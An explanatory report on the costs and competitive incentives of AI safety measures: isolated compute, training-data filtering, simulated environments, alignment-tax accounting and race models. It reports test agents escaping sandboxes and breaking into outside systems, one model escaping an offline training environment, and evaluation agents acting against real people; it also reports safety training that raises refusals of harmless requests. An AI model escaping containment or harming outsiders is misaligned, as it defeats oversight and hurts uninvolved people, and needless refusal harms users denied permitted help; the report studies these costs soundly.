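# Economic incentives for isolated compute, filtered training data and simulated environments in AI safety research

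## The three measures and how their cost is counted

Companies that build large AI systems cannot fully predict how their models will behave, and the models' knowledge could help someone do serious harm. Some of this danger arises long before a model is sold, while its developer is still training or testing it. Safety researchers take the same risk deliberately, because they often have to provoke bad behaviour to study it.

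Three measures make AI safety research less dangerous. A developer can keep the model on machines with little or no connection to outside networks, remove dangerous material from its training text, and let it act in a simulated network or workplace where errors harm nobody. Each measure takes money or time, or makes the model less useful. A developer that adopts them may have rivals that do not, so the decision is as much economic as technical.

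### Isolated compute

Isolated compute means machines that a developer uses to train or test a model, with access to outside networks cut off or tightly restricted. The strictest form is an air gap, where a system has no network connection to the outside world. A looser form is the sandbox, a software environment that limits what a running program can reach. Many setups fall between the two. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US government agencies, recommends single-use machines, an allowlist (a list of permitted network destinations, with everything else blocked) and a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic.

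In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models, its most capable ones, without internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most testing. The decision followed a July incident involving AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox through a software vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

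Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then cut back the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When the company had other agents look for holes, they found weaknesses in almost all of these remaining services. Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and each connection that engineers keep for convenience is another possible way out. An air gap would close them all, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, warned that it would require research teams at data centres around the world.

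Developers use isolation both in training and in evaluation, the testing of what a model can do. In training, isolation matters most during reinforcement learning, because the model is then operating real software. It tries out actions, and the training process strengthens those that score well. Evaluation can need isolation even more, because a tester who wants to know the worst a model could do has to switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse, leaving only the surrounding environment to contain it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers such tests and cautions against relying on prompts or built-in safeguards alone.

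### Filtered training data

Filtering limits what a model knows, while isolation limits what it can reach. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of text. A developer that filters removes chosen material from this text beforehand, such as passages useful for making biological weapons. The decision is hard to reverse because a developer that leaves the passages in can later only try to suppress the knowledge or pay for pretraining again.

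*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied data filtering to open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter them. Isolation offers no protection once such a model is released. Training the model to refuse is weak protection too, because anyone who has the parameters can train the refusal away. Adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder, so the paper presents filtering as a "tamper-resistant" safeguard. Someone who has the missing text can still give it to the model, so filtering protects most against people who lack that text and would not know where to find it.

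Any usefulness a model loses through filtering stays lost after the research ends, for as long as customers use the product. Much of the filtered material is dual-use knowledge, which serves legitimate work as well as serious harm. A model that cannot help a weapon-maker with a virus may also be less help to a vaccine laboratory.

### Simulated environments

A simulated environment is an artificial copy of a website, network, workplace or world in which a developer trains or tests an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built one called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its simulated network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate,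 management and research domains. A model starts on one machine without domain credentials and has to gain administrative control of the research domain. AISI had not deliberately included a route to that control, but two OpenAI models found one in every completed run. Because the network was simulated, no real company was harmed.

A tester who uses a simulation gives up realism. Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy had no real users, no cloud identity services and no security staff to respond to the attack, and that a configuration error let the models begin with more access than AISI had intended. Success in the simulation is therefore weaker evidence about a real, defended network than success in that network would be. A developer that relies on simulation has to spend staff time building it and accept some doubt about how far the results apply to real networks.

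Simulation is used in training as well as in testing, often alongside isolation. An agent learning to browse on a disconnected machine needs a simulated web. OpenAI's solution was an "offline world", which a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes as a cached version of the web in which models can still search and use applications. AISI ran all its Zero Energy evaluations with the internet off, according to researchers quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Simulation restores some of the usefulness lost to isolation, so the cost of isolating a model depends partly on how good a simulation its developer can afford to build.

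### The alignment tax

Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as people intend. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of a safe system compared with one built without the safety work. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the term was popularised by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists Yudkowsky's 2017 page on the development time that alignment adds and a talk Christiano gave in 2020.

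LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses "tax" to mean the money, developer time, extra computing and performance given up to make an AI system safe. It describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unsafe version. With the maximum tax, safety work would destroy all of a system's performance, leaving a choice between an unsafe system and none. Real cases fall somewhere between. In this wide sense the tax also covers isolation and simulation, although isolating a model does not change its aims.

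Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay circulating by January 2023. A performance tax is a loss of capability or usefulness compared with the unaligned baseline. A development tax is what the developer spends on staff, computing, data and equipment. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model can be used.

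*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already separated performance, cost and date, and its scenarios show why combining them into one total can mislead. If a single AI system will improve so fast after passing some threshold that its owner wins outright, a project that arrives 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If the economy instead changes gradually over decades, the same 100 days hardly matter, and capability and price determine which project wins.

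**Performance.** Developers had usually measured this tax as a drop in scores on standard tests. Leike proposed a measure closer to financial cost, which is the extra inference compute (the computing used to run a finished model) that the safer model needs to get back to the old score. If it gets there by always generating two answers and keeping the better one, it uses twice the compute on every task, so the tax is 100%.

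Leike's second example contains a slip. The model has to draw four answers on 10% of tasks and one answer, as before, on the other 90%. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, which is 30% more than the baseline. He writes 4 × 10% = 40%, which counts all four answers as extra even though the baseline model would have produced one of them. Counted this way, his first example would come to 200%.

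The conversion also assumes that more compute can restore the lost performance, which is often untrue for filtered training data. A model that never learned a fact is unlikely to produce it even in a hundred attempts. The filter is meant to have this effect on dangerous facts, but it can also remove harmless facts related to them. That loss cannot be expressed as a percentage of extra compute, so the developer has to estimate the resulting loss in sales.

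Some safety work makes a model more useful, which amounts to a negative tax. InstructGPT was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and human raters on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result is only weak evidence that filtering training data would carry a low tax. Leike points out that the comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety mitigations, which may carry a performance tax.

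**Development.** Leike guessed, admittedly roughly, that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much as GPT-3 to develop. Most of that work did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the cost of a larger, more expensive model. Simulations follow this pattern only partly. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that experts spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. That work did not depend on the size of the model to be tested. But the range stayed difficult for much less time than AISI had expected, and when a simulation becomes too easy for models, someone has to pay for a new one.

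**Delay.** OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model fit for customers the first time. Leike wrote that, by the time of his essay, a team could get a good result within three months because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect the saving to last, since more capable models would eventually need different methods.

Yudkowsky's estimate was harsher. In *Aligning adds time*, on the Alignment Forum, he argued that a careful project would normally need at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever was less. One cause he listed was isolation, since a careful team would not want its AI in close contact with the internet and so could not run its jobs on Amazon's rented servers. He supported the figure with analogies to rockets, hospital equipment and secure operating systems, and with a general argument that software projects overrun.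 It is a reasoned guess about a kind of system that nobody had built. The recorded delays from isolation are much shorter. OpenAI paused frontier training after a model found a way out of the offline world on 20 September 2026, and resumed on 1 October.

### Products and research

Leike argues that such taxes would deter even a company with no rivals. A less capable model is worth less to customers, so the company sells less of it or charges a lower price. Development spending lowers the return on the whole project and discourages investment in it. Each day of delay loses revenue from customers who would have paid for the model as it stood. Competition adds the risk that those customers switch permanently to a rival.

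Timing also discourages safety spending. Developers have to pay for a precaution before anyone knows whether the accident would have happened. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that the possibility of a precaution being unnecessary is more vivid at that point than it will be after a failure.

A laboratory can tolerate a slow or expensive model for safety research, provided the work still gets done, because a model used this way has no customers to lose. Leike gives the example of alignment research carried out by AI systems. If this research would cost 1% of a new model's development cost before any tax, a 1,000% tax would add another 10%, bringing the total to 11%. That would be expensive but possible for a research programme, whereas a product that cost eleven times as much to run as its competitors would be unsaleable.

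The example depends on the untaxed cost being small. At a hundred times that cost, the same research would cost as much as the model. Leike adds that the performance tax must not rise much from one generation of models to the next, or it will compound. He also considers a case in which researchers need to find a lasting solution only once. The percentage hardly matters in that case, but humanity must be able to raise the total sum in time.

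That exemption does not cover delay. Leike warns that if alignment research falls behind the growth of capabilities, somebody has to slow that growth, which would require very difficult coordination. AISI has no product to sell, but it too has lost time to safety measures. After agents misbehaved in one of its tests in the summer of 2026, it suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, about eight weeks after AISI had made the incident public.

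Each of the three measures can be applied to models used only for research or to models meant for sale. A sandbox around a model that only researchers will use imposes a research cost. OpenAI's offline training also shapes models the company plans to sell, so any skill they fail to learn from a cached copy of the web would be a loss to customers.

### A test for adoption

These costs can go on one side of a ledger, with the losses that a measure prevents on the other. The test that follows is this report's own bookkeeping, and none of the works named above states it in this form. A developer gains by adopting a measure if

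fall in accident probability × loss the developer would itself bear > development cost + lost revenue + cost of delay.

The right-hand side is Leike's three taxes expressed in money, with the performance tax counted as lost revenue. The left-hand side is the expected loss that the developer avoids, counting only losses it would itself bear. Economists call a loss that a firm's decision causes to others an externality, and a firm that looks only at its own accounts will leave it out.

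A hypothetical example shows the difference this makes. A measure costs $100 million in total, with $20 million for development, $30 million in lost revenue and $50 million from delay. It lowers the probability of a serious accident by five percentage points. The accident would cost the firm $1 billion and other people $3 billion.

| | The firm alone | Everyone, the firm included |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 billion | $4 billion |
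| Expected loss avoided (5% of it) | $50 million | $200 million |
| Cost of the measure | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result of adopting | −$50 million | +$100 million |

The firm declines, which is the right decision by its own accounts, but society would have been $100 million better off if it had accepted. The example includes no competitors, and nobody in it is reckless or misinformed.

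With these numbers, the firm would adopt the measure at any cost below $50 million, while society would want it adopted at any cost below $200 million. Any one of three changes would make the firm indifferent between adopting the measure and not: halving its cost, doubling the reduction in risk to ten points, or making the firm liable for $2 billion of the $4 billion. Liability has a limit, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the larger the accident, the more of the loss falls on others, regardless of the law.

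The externality is real, even though the sums are invented. The test that led AISI to suspend its work was a single cyber security challenge, which the institute ran 122 times with several models. It had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what an attacker could do with the agents. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and that none of those people had agreed to take part in the test.

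The test is simplified, and the public cost of a measure can differ from $100 million. It can be lower because revenue that the firm loses to a rival is not lost to society, and it can be higher if customers go without a product that was worth more to them than its price. The fall in accident probability is the hardest figure to estimate. A developer can find its development costs in its accounts, but it has only a handful of past accidents from which to judge how much safer a sandbox or a filter has made it. A manager who doubts the five-point fall can therefore reject the measure while accepting the rest of the calculation.

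## The view that these measures are cheap and merely neglected

Some researchers believe that these safety measures usually cost little. They think developers decline them mainly because nobody has tested them properly or shown how to fit them into existing work. On this view, even a firm that counts only its own losses would adopt many of them once it had good figures.

Most published measurements come from alignment training, which changes how a model behaves. They are direct evidence about the alignment tax in general but only indirect evidence about isolation and filtering.

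### Costs that do not grow with the model

One argument for this view builds on the point in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the model's size. If alignment cost 10% as much as GPT-3, which is within Leike's range, the same work would cost only 1% as much as a model with ten times the budget. Leike adds that in practice developers tend to put a larger team on a more expensive model. Holders of this view can reply that these developers are choosing to spend more and could get the original level of safety at the original cost.

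The labour may also be getting cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) describes AI agents that invented and tested ways to correct ten faults, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small open-weight models. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers. Five agents working on one fault for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, excluding the cost of the compute used to train the models.

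The study also tested the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial Anthropic model. In about 60 hours, an agent found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Larger models did need more computing. On the small models, each attempt took about half an hour on one processor. On two models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, where the agents worked on ten faults at once, each run used twelve agents with eight processors each for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours. That is still modest compared with training such a model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 processor-hours to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and one with 72 billion would need roughly ten times as many for the same amount of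 text. The search for a safety method would then add about 8% to the processor-hours used for training.

Isolation and filtering are only partly fixed costs. A team can reuse its filtering software, but it has to run the software over every new body of text, and a larger model needs more isolated machines.

### Measures ruled out before testing

Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining*, argues that filtering pretraining data is a simple and intuitive measure that many people ruled out and that remains understudied. He was responding to doubts that someone at a leading AI company had raised informally, and he wanted to know whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether it had used a plain list of banned words or a filter with several stages, whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless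 ones on neighbouring subjects, and how much harmless knowledge had disappeared along with the dangerous kind.

A crude filter's poor performance is weak evidence about how well a careful one would work. But O'Brien does not claim that filtering is free. He expects simple filters to have trouble removing dangerous knowledge precisely, and he reports that two research groups wanted to measure how the results change with model size but lacked the computing power. His argument is a good reason to test filters on larger models, but a much weaker reason to assume that filtering will be cheap at that scale.

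### Methods that fit existing training

Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and barely reduces general capability. Their technique adds text to the training data. They compared four models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers deleted documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with repeats of the remaining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well when the stakes were high.

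The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. On the questions that the artificial documents had covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text and 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Training on documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%. On 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the documents about well-behaved AI still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. The difference persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

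This technique needs no new algorithm or filter. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try several versions on a model it already has without paying for pretraining each time.

The average score on seven tests of general capability fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added good examples throughout training, and to 47% when they added them late. Filtering out text about AI lowered the average by one point. The paper calls the loss of capability minimal, but some scores fell further than the average. With good examples throughout, scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%. With late insertion, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 53% to 47%, although the paper describes them as largely unchanged. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers trained each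 version only once and could not tell how much of any difference was due to chance. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written actions is a simple test of behaviour.

### What alignment training has cost in capability

The first InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI repaired most of the damage by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that follows pretraining. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defines the tax as an inevitable sacrifice, found that remedies in later work also reduced it but left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume a loss is unavoidable.

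Recent experiments give very different figures. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning and others that followed a short, fixed thought. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on safety and on ordinary problems together. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports on safety fine-tuning of four small models.

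| Work | Parameters | Test of capability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Average of seven tests | −2 to −4 |
| Huang and colleagues, long reasoning | 32 billion | Average of three reasoning tests | −7.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, short thought | 32 billion | Average of three reasoning tests | −30.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | Average of five tests | −0.7 to +1.5 |
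| Sun and colleagues | 671 billion | MMLU | −1.3 |
| *Addition by Subtraction* | 2 to 8 billion | MMLU | −3.2 to +0.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 to 7 billion | Following detailed instructions | −9.5 to −12.0 in five of ten runs |

How much a safety measure weakens a model depends heavily on the method. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, training on refusals with a short thought cut harmful answers from 60% to under 1%, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. Training on refusals with long reasoning did less damage, but 31% of answers were still harmful. The cheaper of the two training runs took ten minutes on eight processors, so a safety measure can cost almost nothing to develop and still make a product much worse.

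Sun and colleagues tried to remove the conflict mathematically. Each training step combines an adjustment that improves safety, *g*ₛ, with one that improves reasoning, *g*ᵣ. The two conflict when their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, which means that they point in partly opposite directions. In that case the method replaces the safety adjustment with

*g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ.

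The method deletes only the part of the safety adjustment that would undo the reasoning. This protection is an approximation that holds for small steps, and some individual scores still fell. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one coding test, and its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 4.7% before training to 22.3% after. Those refusals make the model less useful to customers, but a mathematics exam does not measure them.

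The agents in the Anthropic study faced the same problem. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on MMLU, school mathematics or instruction-following. With only 200 or 300 questions per test, however, they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten runs and mathematics scores in seven, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten. Any one of those falls could be chance, but all ten are harder to explain that way, even though the runs shared five base models and one set of questions.

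On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined measure of safety. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. So far, the agents have achieved much higher safety scores only by making the model less helpful.

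### A negative tax

A stronger version of the view holds that safety work can make a product better. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as its main example. In RLHF, the method behind InstructGPT, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This made models less toxic and also much more useful. All the leading developers adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it, including some that may, according to the essay, care little about alignment. The essay expresses the hope that researchers will find other safety techniques that become commercial necessities. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares such techniques to the design ideas behind the F-16 fighter, which military leaders at first dismissed as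 naive.

The essay quotes a 2022 finding by Anthropic that alignment training improved large models but reduced the performance of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Many of the losses in the table might therefore disappear at commercial scale, because most of the models were smaller than that. But the model that lost 31 points had 32 billion parameters, so a badly chosen method can still harm a larger model.

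One reader of the essay objected that human raters in RLHF reward harmless answers as well as helpful ones, and that a developer that rewarded only helpfulness would probably get a more capable model. On this account, training the model to refuse still reduces its capability, but the gains from helpfulness training make up for the loss. The essay's defenders replied that RLHF changes far more than refusals, and that developers adopt it as a whole. Both points can be true, because a developer may gain overall from RLHF and still have a reason to leave out the part that restricts the model.

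This objection matters more for isolation and filtering, because neither comes with helpfulness training. RLHF made InstructGPT more useful by making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use, whereas filtering removes knowledge and isolation removes access. The loss from filtering can be small, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the filtered model lost one point on average, but there was no gain in usefulness. Few customers would miss the text about AI that was deleted there, though removing dual-use knowledge would affect more of them.

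Chen and colleagues tested the effect of isolation by repeating the search for a remedy to sycophancy with and without internet access. Agents with internet access closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Agents without it closed 29.4% when they had a literature review compiled beforehand, and 20.7% when they had neither. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than the differences between these figures, so the apparent benefit of disconnection may be noise. For this narrow task, the literature review seems to have been an adequate substitute for live internet access.

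Isolation and filtering can still pay for themselves by preventing accidents, but a measure with a negative tax would be worth adopting even if no accident ever happened.

### Why cheap measures are not universal

Developers adopted RLHF without any rule requiring it. People who think isolation and filtering are also cheap have to explain why these measures did not spread in the same way.

Lack of evidence partly explains the neglect. The researchers most eager to publish results on filtering have struggled to afford large experiments, and companies that run their own need not publish them. Attention may be another factor. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* says that before a launch, developers easily picture both the chance that a precaution proves unnecessary and the threat of a faster rival. A firm may also decline a measure it knows is cheap if it expects the measure to save even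 less.

OpenAI's decision to train without the live internet fits the neglect account quite well. If live access was already unnecessary before the July escape, OpenAI had neglected a cheap precaution. But the company may have thought the precaution expensive all along and accepted the expense after seeing what an escape could do. Its public explanation fits both accounts, and only its internal estimates from before July could show which is right.

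## The view that competition makes even a small cost decisive

People who hold this view can accept that many safety measures are cheap, but they doubt that a low cost is enough to get them adopted. A developer with rivals must consider the cost of a measure, the accidents it would prevent, and the customers or lead the developer would lose to a firm that skips it. Companies may therefore all skip the same measure even if they would all prefer to be careful.

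### Customers who can leave

Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. A company whose product costs 10% more than its competitors' could lose many customers in the long run. He assumes the companies start with about equally capable models, so the difference between them comes from the tax. Many customers use these models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model, and can switch suppliers easily.

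Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike points out that this is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways. His 10% figure is also a judgement, and he offers no data on how many customers a tax of that size would drive away.

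In a hypothetical market with two identical firms, a safety measure costs each firm $40 million and saves it $50 million in expected accident losses. A firm without rivals would adopt it and gain $10 million. But if only one of the two firms adopts it, customers switch to the other and take $30 million of profit with them.

| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | +$10 million | −$20 million |
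| Firm skips | +$30 million | $0 |

The firm earns more by skipping the measure, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both skip it and gain nothing, although each would have gained $10 million if both had adopted it. If only $5 million of profit moved between the firms, adopting would be the better choice in both columns. A small cost is therefore decisive only when it drives away enough business to cancel the measure's value to the firm.

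Economists call such an outcome a market failure, and Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, regard it as a reason to regulate AI risk, separate from the externality that exists even without competition. In their model, a monopolist releases its product at the right time for society if two ratios are equal: the harm an accident does to others divided by the firm's own liability, and the benefit customers get beyond the price they pay divided by the firm's profit. If an accident would cost the firm $1 billion and other people $3 billion, the first ratio is 3, so the firm would choose the right time if its customers' benefit were three times its profit. With two firms, each may release too early even when the ratios match, because each wants to be first. Making firms pay for more of the harm would not by itself remove that motive.

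A rival can skip a precaution most easily when no law requires it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. They add that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to require some practices by law.

### A race for a single prize

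*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

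A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with full enmity (*e* = 1) considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have full enmity, and both know that one has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 without losing, which brings its score down to 0.5. The other team can match that score only by taking no precautions, and it gains nothing by doing so because its AI would then be certain to fail. If the leader chose 0.4, its score would fall to 0.4 and the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. The other team would then have almost a 10% chance of success, which it prefers to the leader's victory. The leader therefore stops at 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 0.7.

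In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it. But letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to undercut.

The paper then averages over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, teams differ greatly in skill and gain relatively little by cutting corners. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster at full enmity:

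| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks, from a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

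The researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Enmity between teams determines whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's. For example, with two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public.

The model supports the claim that small costs are decisive only if leading developers are close together, as Leike assumes they are. If *μ* is 10, taking every precaution sets a team back by a tenth of the range of capabilities. The leader skips precautions only when its lead is smaller than that. With two teams and public information, the lead is large enough for the leader to take every precaution in 81% of races, and the overall risk is about 10%.

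### One budget for safety and performance

Teams in that model receive their capability by chance, whereas real developers have to buy it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled firms that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. This division is the safety-performance trade-off, and each firm makes it according to two formulas:

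performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute for performance and safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the firm is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly each result improves with more compute. The important term is *θ*, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. The safety level *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance.

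Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner collects the prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every firm suffers a loss.

A small disadvantage matters much less in this contest than in a race where the highest score always wins. If one of two equal firms accepts a 10% loss of performance, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Under the rule Armstrong and colleagues used, a firm with any shortfall against an otherwise equal rival loses the race. Much of the disagreement about small costs therefore depends on how sharply a slight disadvantage reduces a firm's rewards, which neither paper measured.

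#### When dearer compute raises safety

Raising the price of compute for everyone makes firms buy less of it for both performance and safety. For identical firms, Jensen and colleagues found that this raises safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, meaning that performance harms safety enough that spending less on both makes the system safer. They word the condition differently in their introduction, but their algebra supports this version.

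Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and that a firm with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster halves its spending on both safety and performance. If *θ* is 2, its chance rises to 85%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If *θ* is 0.5, its chance falls to 77%, because the firm loses more safety from cutting safety work than it gains from having a weaker system.

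#### Whom to subsidise

The researchers also considered a government or cloud provider offering cheaper compute to one firm. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured one can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. The result also assumes that better performance brings no reward except a higher chance of winning. A firm that valued performance for its own sake would keep spending on it.

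If one firm is better at turning compute into performance, the choice of which firm to subsidise depends on *θ*. When the trade-off is steep, subsidising the better firm is safer than subsidising its rival, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on it. In the researchers' example, where the subsidy halved the price of compute, giving no subsidy was safer still at the steepest trade-offs. When the trade-off is weak and any firm could cause the disaster, subsidising the less productive firm is better, because it might otherwise cut corners to keep up.

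Subsidising the most careful firm can also backfire. It reliably helps only when the firms differ greatly in how hard they think safety is to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the firms differ only a little, the subsidy may push the less careful one to take more risks. In many cases where the firms differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the less worried firm was safer, because the more worried firm would not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

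Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. The formula for safety is also partly a guess, because little research existed on how safety improves with compute.

#### Isolated machines

Isolated testing fits this model well because a processor reserved for it cannot train the next product at the same time. Suppose one of two equal firms moves 5% of the compute it used for performance to isolated tests. If *β* is 0.5, its performance falls by about 2.5% and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 49.4%. That loss could matter if the prize were enormous, but it would hardly force the firm to abandon testing.

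If a developer isolates its main training runs, as OpenAI has begun to do, performance becomes more expensive as well as safety. If every developer had to do this, the effect would resemble a general rise in the price of compute, which makes firms safer only when *θ* is above the threshold. Isolation would also provide containment, in addition to this effect. If only one developer isolates its training, its rivals are in the same position as firms with a subsidy.

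A firm could not easily use isolated machines to serve customers, so a subsidy for those machines alone looks safer than one for compute in general. But the firm might have bought the machines anyway, and could then spend the money it saved on performance. Jensen and colleagues charged the same price for both uses of compute, so their results do not show how much money firms would divert this way.

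### Testing the assumptions

Competition is a race for a single prize only if coming second is almost worthless. An essay in Lawfare argues that this isn't true of AI. It says that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals soon copy or reverse-engineer what a leader knows, and that AI products have few network effects, the advantages a product gains because many people already use it. If so, a precaution that delays a product by a month might cost little more than a month's sales.

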